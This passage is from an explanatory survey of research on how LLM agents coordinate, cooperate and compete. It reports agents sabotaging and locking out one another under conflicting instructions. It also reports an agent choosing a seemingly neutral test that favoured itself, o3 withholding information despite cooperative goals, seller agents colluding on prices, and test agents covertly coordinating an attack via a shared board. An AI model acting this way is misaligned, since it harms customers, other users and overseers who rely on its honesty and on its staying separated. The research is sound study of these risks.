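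Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the wrong expectations. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, but an agent in this test can't check anything its partner says about its code. They suggest making promises easier to verify, for example by pasting the exact definition of a new function into a message. Some successful pairs did something similar without being told to, though this was rare. They agreed on exact line ranges, or one agent offered two complete plans and the other picked one.

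The isolation also makes these tasks harder than most programming jobs, where colleagues can look at each other's work as it develops.

### Swarms with a shared repository

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger project with a shared code repository and a forum. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

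Anthropic tracked how many pull requests the team merged and how much the agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the share that other agents had written, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is low because the agent did most of its work in a file that it wrote almost entirely itself.

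| Model | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few in large teams | Some |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Some |

Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but left most of them unfinished. The pull requests often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Teams using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem by having each agent keep to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 team merged most of its work while also sharing files, though no team shared very much.

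So newer models coordinated better in one sense. Keeping to separate files is a good way to coordinate, and some of the successful pairs in *CooperBench* did this. But it avoids the hard part, changing code that other agents depend on. The model that handled such changes best was the newest of the five, but it was a Sonnet model, which ranks below Opus and Mythos in Anthropic's range.

None of the teams produced a good game. The games ran at speeds people couldn't follow, and their controls were baffling. Giving the agents set roles or putting one of them in charge made little difference. A project can therefore fail even when a high share of its pull requests are merged, because merging shows only that the agents' changes could coexist.

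### Eighteen agents, one name

In an early version of the game project, 30 agents using the same model started at the same moment. Each could create a branch, a named line of work in the repository, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The agents needed different names, so the tendency of similar LLMs to choose the same focal point hindered them. This result would have been impressive if they had been trying to match each other.

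As with identical robots at a doorway, a better partner model wouldn't necessarily help, because all 18 agents could avoid the popular name by switching to the same second choice. They need something that differs between them, such as an agent number that each one adds to the name.

Agents also made similar choices in larger decisions. When Anthropic told each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another test, agents that shared a limited job queue all tried to get ahead by submitting requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

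Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often use different models. But the shared errors in Hanabi are a reason to expect that copies of a more accurate model will still share many of their remaining mistakes.

### Pooling scattered facts

The same report contains some of the best evidence that more capable models do coordinate better. In one experiment, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. Anthropic divided the facts so that the ones all four agents knew favored the wrong option.

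Suppose all four agents know the same three good things about Ana, and each also knows a different good thing about Ben. Each starts out preferring Ana because it knows more good things about her. Together, they know four good things about Ben and only three about Ana. They will choose Ben only if they mention what each alone knows and take the others' facts seriously.

Groups using Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. If four agents each flipped a coin, the right option would get at least three votes about 31% of the time (5 out of 16 cases). Most of the other models' groups therefore did no better than guessing, and some did worse.

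A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, whichever model it used. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 was just better at weighing up candidates. The other models failed because they couldn't get the relevant facts in front of the group and act on them.

A better partner model could explain that. To know that a fact is worth mentioning, an agent has to recognise that the others don't have it. But Mythos 5 may simply have listed everything it knew, or been more willing to change its mind. Anthropic reports only how the groups voted, so it isn't clear which of these explains the result. Even the best groups failed about one time in seven, and giving all the facts to one agent is much more reliable where that is possible.

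### Spotting a liar

A second experiment comes closer to testing a partner model directly. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped. If one scout reported that a road was fast and two others that it was slow, the agent had reason to trust the first one less from then on.

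Anthropic compared the agents with a simple program that trusts every report and another that ignores a scout as soon as two others contradict it. Newer models did better, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios. In the route-choosing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85% as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

In this test, the agent has to learn something about a partner, the decision depends on it, and the score shows whether the agent used it. The first three steps of the argument appear to hold. But the scouts followed a script, so the test doesn't show how well an agent would cope with a liar that changes its story when the agent stops believing it.

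The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. Choosing Ben requires listening to one agent against the apparent consensus, while catching the liar requires ignoring one scout that the others contradict. A model that had only become more trusting, or more suspicious, would therefore do better on one test and worse on the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, so it was probably better at judging which information to believe.

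Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence. In its view, all the models understand in the abstract that sources can have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they don't reliably act on this without a prompt. That is the gap between knowing and doing that earlier experiments found in rock-paper-scissors and Overcooked. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that the gap can shrink, at least when the agents share a goal and only need to exchange evidence. (Anthropic's tests of agents with conflicting instructions were less encouraging.)

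### Coordination through a shared notebook

Agents can also coordinate without modelling a partner. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and one shared place to save notes. The instructions described this store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

Two of the four agents had tasks that depended on each other's results. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 34 × 39 = 1,326, but neither had the other's number, so each had to save its result and find the other's. The remaining two agents had problems they could solve alone.

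Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models from three companies. Each row of the table shows in how many runs one of the two linked agents saved something, any agent read an entry written by another, and both linked agents gave the right answer:

| Model | Valid runs | Saved something | Read another's entry | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
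| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Higher-tier models did not reliably do better than lower-tier models from the same company. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, often succeeded, and Google's Pro model never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better than Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model from a higher tier.

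The main difference was whether the agents wrote anything down. Agents almost always read another agent's entry when the store listed one (in 493 of 501 runs, counting a later replication). Abrahamsson and colleagues also put both halves of the answer in the store before the agents started. Claude Sonnet 5 then succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had written nothing in the first test, succeeded in all 50. Both models could use a partner's result, but they hadn't left one for their partner to find.

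The agents also had to look in the store again after their partner had written to it. The original instructions told them to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. With that clause, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed it, they did so in only 1 of 50. The agents still checked the store at the start, when it was empty, but didn't check it again later. They also saved their own results less often.

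As far as these experiments can show, GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated because their habits of saving and checking notes happened to suit the task, not because they were writing for a partner's benefit. When each agent secretly had a private store instead of a shared one, the agents saved results just as often but never succeeded. A search of the recorded reasoning found that only 21 of the 381 linked agents that read another agent's entry had mentioned another worker or anyone else.

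This complicates the argument. Coordination could be almost perfect with hardly any sign of a partner model. It could also disappear when one ordinary clause was removed from the instructions, even though the model was the same, so a team like this is reliable only as long as its instructions don't change.

A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original program, and found much the same pattern. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated 28 percentage points less often, and formatting errors ruined all but one of the runs with GPT-5.4. When this researcher reworded the tasks, both linked GPT-6 Astra agents were correct in only 13 of 50 runs, but the reasoning setting had also changed. The problems were very small, every team consisted of copies of one model, and the tasks gave both agents the same names for the missing values, which made the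 entries easier to recognise.

The most striking case is Claude Sonnet 5, which was the best of Anthropic's five models at sharing files in the game project, where it knew it had teammates, but one of the worst here, where it didn't know it had any. That makes it hard to rank models by a single ability to coordinate.

Coordination through shared storage is not always welcome. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate during testing used a shared message board to organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson describes this as unsanctioned coordination in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

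### When a team beats one agent

A more capable model can improve a team's performance while reducing the advantage of a team over a single agent. Suppose a single agent completes 30% of tasks with a weak model and 60% with a stronger one, while a team completes 36% with the weak model and 57% with the stronger one. The team does better with the stronger model, but someone using that model would complete more tasks with a single agent.

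Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found a pattern like this across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinating agent, talked to each other directly, or did both. Each team had roughly the same total computing budget as the single agent, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

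| Task | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and used much of its budget on messages.

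More capable models made better teams in every design. But when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually made results worse, because there is less room to improve on a strong agent and the overhead of coordinating remains.

The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. Performance on all three tasks above it fell with most team designs, but teams that talked directly did slightly better on office tasks. Below it, the results were mixed, and only financial analysis improved with every design. The threshold is therefore more reliable for predicting when a team will hurt performance than when it will help. The losses on software were also small for most designs. The best one averaged 51.1% instead of 52.2%, a difference of about two out of 160 attempts (eight models on 20 problems each).

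Kim and colleagues' preprint presents their formula as a scaling principle. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and reports that it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of test cases on the software and command-line tasks. The full formula is much better at choosing between designs than at predicting how well they will do. Both versions report that it picks the best design for 87% of combinations held back from the fitting, but explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

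The preprint also reports that teams whose agents worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Searching software for security flaws is another job that divides well. Anthropic had a team of 45 agents using Mythos Preview search 15 projects while sharing a forum. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working alone on assigned sections found 21. But the team used about four times as much computation, and about half of its finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the parts that both groups searched, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw. Both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team helped mainly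 by looking in different places.

Some jobs need more than one agent. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. Miners might have to supply ore to a smelter, who then supplies iron to a smith. The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52.0% of tasks as a team, while a single agent with every role and item completed 28.6%. Each agent gets one action per round and the number of rounds is limited, so a team can do much more before the rounds run out.

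Sending more messages didn't make these teams better. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and completed 36% of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11. Shu and colleagues found that 38% of Gemini's faulty messages were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks to make a staff that the wizard had already made. They think this probably happens because agents misjudge what their teammates know or have done, but they didn't test this.

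They also let one agent see every message and coordinate the team, which raised success to 60.0%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the results for this test are consistent with a sample of 35 tasks rather than 100, and Gemini's ordinary team completed 54.3% of a 35-task sample used elsewhere in the study. If the two samples were the same, the team with the coordinator completed only two more tasks.

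## Agents with competing goals

Apart from the Diplomacy players, most of the agents discussed so far shared a goal, so better information could help all of them. When agents have separate goals, an accurate model can also help one agent gain at the others' expense.

### A game in which giving never pays

Economists study this conflict with public-goods games. Suppose four agents each have 20 tokens and decide at the same moment how many to put in a shared pot. A program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, regardless of who contributed. Each token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 to the agent that gave it and 0.4 to each of the others. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write agent *i*'s payoff as

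$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_j c_j}{N}$$

where *e* is the number of tokens each agent starts with, *c*ᵢ is how many agent *i* gives, α is the multiplier and *N* is the number of agents. With *e* = 20, α = 1.6 and *N* = 4, one agent's payoffs are:

| | Other three give nothing | Other three give everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives nothing | 20 | 44 |
| Agent gives everything | 8 | 32 |

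Giving everything costs the agent 12 tokens in both columns. If the agents play only once and each cares only about its own tokens, agents with a perfect model of the game will all give nothing and finish with 20 tokens each, when they could have had 32. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a perfect model of the other players wouldn't help.

Repetition can change that. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that every agent gives everything until someone gives less, then gives nothing from then on. An agent that stops giving gains 12 tokens now, because it gets 44 instead of 32. It then loses 12 in every later round, because it gets 20 instead of 32. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so continuing to give is at least as good when

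$$12 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 12$$

or when δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, the agent can expect four more rounds, so it would give up 48 tokens later to gain 12 now. The same foresight that recommended keeping the tokens now recommends giving them away. (With seven agents, each token returns only 0.23 to the giver, and δ has to be at least 0.56.)

But giving nothing is still an equilibrium. An agent that expects the others to give nothing loses 12 tokens by giving, however long the game lasts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves both points more generally. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-shot game, enough repetition can make that outcome an equilibrium, but the worse equilibrium remains.

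The agents also must not know when the game will end, for the same reason as in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that contributions commonly collapsed in a known final round.

### Do reasoning models give less?

If better reasoning makes an agent see that giving doesn't pay, LLMs trained to reason before answering should give less in a one-shot game. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with four players and a multiplier of 2, so each unit returned half a unit to the giver. Each model had 100 trials and could give everything or nothing:

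| Models compared | Gave, without reasoning | Gave, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning version gave less often in every pair, though the difference was small for Claude. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o split the decision into 15 reasoning steps, and it gave in 33% of trials, down from 96%. But GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one five-step example, the last step included protecting its own interests. Some of the drop may therefore come from a more selfish goal rather than a better understanding of the game.

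The models also affected each other's choices. In mixed groups that played ten rounds, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept more and benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. But GPT-4o gave less over time in these groups, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Agents could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Four models without special reasoning training gave 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents gave five or fewer. The reasoning models gave 5.4 to 12.6, and o1-mini gave five or fewer 69% of the time.

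Models didn't always give less when they reasoned more, though. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The high setting had only one run. Its agents spent heavily on punishment and earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

The agents' instructions complicate the comparison. Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal, so each model had to assume one. When Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, newer models almost always refused to cooperate in one-shot games, with or without reasoning. In their three-player game, GPT-4o withheld its contribution about 80% of the time, although it had nearly always given in Li and Shirado's game, which had the same return of half a unit. The prompts and group sizes differed, but the contrast suggests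 that the goal a model assumes may matter as much as how well it reasons.

Reasoning often reduces giving in a one-shot game, but it doesn't reliably make a model less cooperative in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models across several kinds of game. In three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning version planned more strategically, but this had no consistent effect on cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3, the opposite of Li and Shirado's result, while two versions of Gemini hardly differed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

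### When foresight favours cooperation

Foresight makes agents more likely to cooperate when their own future depends on how they treat others now. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports an example from games in which agents could give up some of their own reward to help each other. The more that future rounds counted towards their rewards, the more the agents helped, especially the reasoning models. When the game had a fixed end, the reasoning models stopped helping entirely, while some ordinary chat models continued.

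Cooperation also depends on how the partner behaves. In the repeated games in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. They always cooperated in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The non-reasoning models didn't always do so, so in this game a better understanding did lead to more cooperation.

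The rules around a game can give agents a similar reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested several such rules in four social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. On their scale, 0 is the average payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Average result |
|---|---|
| Play once | 0.07 |
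| Keep playing with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Change partners, but see each new partner's record | 0.32 |
| Also see the records of that partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Let a mediator choose for those who opt in | 0.70 |
| Agree on payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.80 |

Most of these rules could in theory support full cooperation, but contracts worked much better than reputation in practice. A contract changes the payoffs. In the four-player public-goods game, an agent loses 0.6 for every token it gives, so it would gain by giving if the others agreed to pay it a total of 0.7 per token. The others would also gain, because together they receive 1.2 from each token.

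These agents did worse on average when they saw the longer record about strangers, although chance could explain the drop. *The Memory Curse* (2026) similarly argues that remembering more past rounds can make LLM agents less willing to cooperate. A more complete record gives an agent more past offences to hold against a partner, as well as more reasons to trust it.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. In one-shot games, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Competition for higher payoffs can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the rules.

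### Leaving the last apple

Selfish agents that share a resource can have a reason to hold back even without contracts, because if they take everything now, none of them will have anything later. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes earlier simulations of fishing, grazing and pollution in which most LLM groups failed because they reasoned poorly about the long-term effects of overuse. Prompting agents to consider future consequences led them to use the resource more sustainably.

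*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) tested learned world models in this kind of setting. Two agents shared a patch of apples and earned a reward for each apple they ate. Apples grew back faster when more remained nearby, but none grew back once the agents ate the last one. Each agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game.

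Ríos and colleagues trained agents with DreamerV2, a world-model program, and compared them with agents trained by two model-free methods. All had 2,000 practice games. The model-free agents kept eating every apple in the patch. When one apple was left, the DreamerV2 agents waited for more to grow back, so they ate more on average.

This supports the argument that better world models help, even among agents with selfish rewards. The model let an agent foresee that eating the last apple would reduce its own later reward. Even an agent living alone would have a good reason to leave that apple.

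But the model also helped the agents compete. When Ríos and colleagues examined its forecasts, they found that the model predicted the other agent eating apples and treated that agent as a threat to attack. Temporarily removing the other agent left more apples and made the attacker less likely to be hit. The main score was the average number of apples per agent, which doesn't show how fairly the agents shared them. One agent repeatedly removing its rival and looking after the patch could also have produced a good average.

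The comparison also doesn't isolate the world model, because the three learning methods differ in other ways. World models often help agents learn from less practice, so the model-free agents might have caught up if they had played more than 2,000 games. The result covers only two agents on a single patch, where each agent can easily predict that its own overeating will hurt it. With a hundred agents, one agent's restraint would do much less to preserve the patch.

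Foresight is less useful when agents can't all survive even if they show restraint. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies five LLM agents that share a fishery. When fish were plentiful, letting the agents write their own rules raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish to support all five, though longer reasoning recovered part of it.

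### Help that costs nothing

Many kinds of teamwork involve no such sacrifice. Forwarding a document takes almost no effort and may save a colleague hours of work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether LLM agents help in such cases.

Ten copies of the same model had 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task required four out of 100 pieces of information, and each agent started with a different set of pieces. A public directory showed who had what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

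Only the agent that submitted a task earned its $10,000 revenue, so helping others didn't change an agent's own earnings. But every agent's instructions were to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others. The best approach was therefore to ask for every missing piece, send every piece that others requested, and submit each task as soon as it was complete. A program that did this completed 204 tasks.

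Yadav and colleagues then separated unwillingness to help from inability to do the job by automating half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program requested every missing piece, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to send it. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204:

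| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information willingly but was bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 was good at asking but often failed to share. It completed nearly every possible task when help was guaranteed, but very few when it depended on other copies of itself. In the normal condition, those copies truthfully answered only 60% of requests. If an agent needs four pieces of information and asks once for each, it gets all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so even moderate withholding can greatly reduce task completion.

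o3's private notes suggest that it often withheld information deliberately. About 39% of them contained phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information a bargaining chip, although it could have shared it without losing it. These agents knew who needed what and could do the work, but many acted as if they were competing, even though their instructions gave them a common goal. This is a failure of the fifth step of the argument.

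The evidence about o3-mini is less clear. In the normal condition, it answered 95% of requests and completed three times as many tasks as the stronger o3. Its output fell from 103 tasks to 35 when a program made the requests. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why more complete requests would make a team perform worse. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained the same signs of deliberate withholding, even in a set of runs that averaged 27 tasks. The large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

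Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' scores here and their general capability (*r* = 0.16). The correlation covers only eight models, so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, but o3 did much worse than o3-mini. A more capable model can therefore be a worse teammate, though these results don't show how often this happens.

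### Instructions, payments and privacy

They also tried three ways to improve cooperation. The first told agents exactly what to do: request everything needed, send everything requested, and submit finished tasks immediately. Another paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they shared. The last hid other agents' revenues and public messages. This table shows the number of tasks completed:

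| Model | Normal | Exact steps | Payment | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

Payment nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the explanation that it had been unwilling to help for free, but it still completed only half of the possible tasks. Giving the models exact steps helped all eight and worked better than payment for all except o3. GPT-5-mini had looked unwilling in the automated tests, yet the exact steps doubled its output without changing its rewards. It may have understood "cooperate" as permission to trade, which the exact steps ruled out.

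Hiding information helped o3-mini and GPT-5-mini but seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4. This test also removed the agents' notes from earlier rounds, so the results don't show whether seeing each other's revenues had made the agents competitive.

These models date from 2025, and each team consisted of copies of one model. The simplest remedy would still be easy to try with newer models. A developer who wants agents to share information can tell them to send it whenever another agent asks, instead of telling them to cooperate and hoping they interpret that correctly.

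### Three incompatible instructions

Sometimes the instructions create the conflict. Besides its software experiments in which agents shared a project, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to convert, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. They had four hours, and only one version could run at a time.

When an agent found that its work had been undone, it quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. All the models Anthropic tested began to sabotage the other agents' work and protect their own. The assumption was wrong, because every agent was following its instructions. A better partner model would have included that fact, and in many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised it, apologised and asked a person to decide.

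Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. It counted a trial as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of trials. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled.

Anthropic suspects that part of the difference is whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation and will react. If so, this is a good example of foresight helping agents with conflicting goals. But the experiment didn't measure what the agents believed about each other, and the models differ in many other ways. Mythos 5 might have been more willing to stop and ask for help without understanding the others any better. Asking the agents during each run what they thought the others wanted would help separate these explanations.

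The 98% figure measures how conflicts ended, not how safely the agents behaved before then. In some runs that ended in a truce, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 first locked out the other agents, then reversed the lockout. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster. If a lockout had interrupted access to a hospital's records for an hour, the truce wouldn't have undone the damage.

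In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest over whose version performed best. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. After it won, the others accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. This ended the conflict, but anyone who needed one of the other versions would not have got it.

### Copies that defect together

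Agents that predict each other well can also all do badly. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. An agent that expects its copies to defect has no reason to cooperate, so accurate predictions can help keep them all defecting.

Similarity can have the opposite effect if an agent expects its partner to match its choice. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents that always choose alike get 1 each by cooperating and 0 each by defecting. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling LLMs how similar they were to their partner could lead them to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Getting them to cooperate was much harder in a public-goods game with more than two players.

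Individual and group interests also conflicted when Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with requests. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the queue picks a request at random. Each agent has a 10% chance of being next. If one agent doubles its rate, its chance rises to 2/11, or 18%. If all ten double their rates, each is back to 10% and the queue has twice as much traffic. An accurate model of the queue therefore gives every agent a reason to send more requests, unless the agents can agree on a limit and trust each other to keep it.

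### Good coordination at the customer's expense

Sellers are similarly tempted to undercut each other, and customers benefit when they do. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove it, because competing sellers with identical costs may also charge the same low price. Under collusion, prices stay above the competitive level.

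The reasoning behind it is the same as in the repeated public-goods game. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for a product and charge 16, and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If the sellers match, each sells 30 and makes a profit of 180. One that cuts its price to 15.99 sells all 90 and makes about 539. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, it makes nothing from then on. With *n* sellers and a probability δ of another round, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

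$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

δ must be at least 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. A seller that foresees its rivals' response can therefore keep its price high without exchanging any messages. All five steps of the argument can hold here, including that the sellers know what matters, act on it, choose compatible prices and want the joint outcome, but customers pay more as the sellers coordinate better.

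Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that seller agents could gradually start keeping prices high without an explicit communication channel. In another simulation, pairs of agents gave each other priority for cheap computing time and left others waiting. Telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often did not stop them when they still gained by breaking the rule. Hiding the public prices might make it harder for sellers to match each other, but customers need those prices to find the cheapest seller.

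## Two results from game theory: unreliable messages and readable source code

Many of the agents discussed so far knew too little about their partners or didn't use what they knew. Game theorists have studied two cases in which agents know far more. In the first, two agents can confirm a fact to each other hundreds of times, but any message may get lost, and they can fail to coordinate even though they want almost the same thing. In the second, each agent can read the other's source code before it acts, and the two can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once.

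### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them learns which situation they are in. Suppose two agents each run half of an online shop. On most days, both should stay on their usual server. On one day in ten, the server is about to fail and both should move to a backup, but only agent 1 gets the warning. In each cell below, the first number is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

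| | Healthy server | Failing server |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both move | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Only agent 1 moves | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Only agent 2 moves | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |

When the server is failing, agent 1's computer automatically sends a warning. If the warning arrives, agent 2's computer automatically confirms it, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability *e*, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to move. With *e* = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average.

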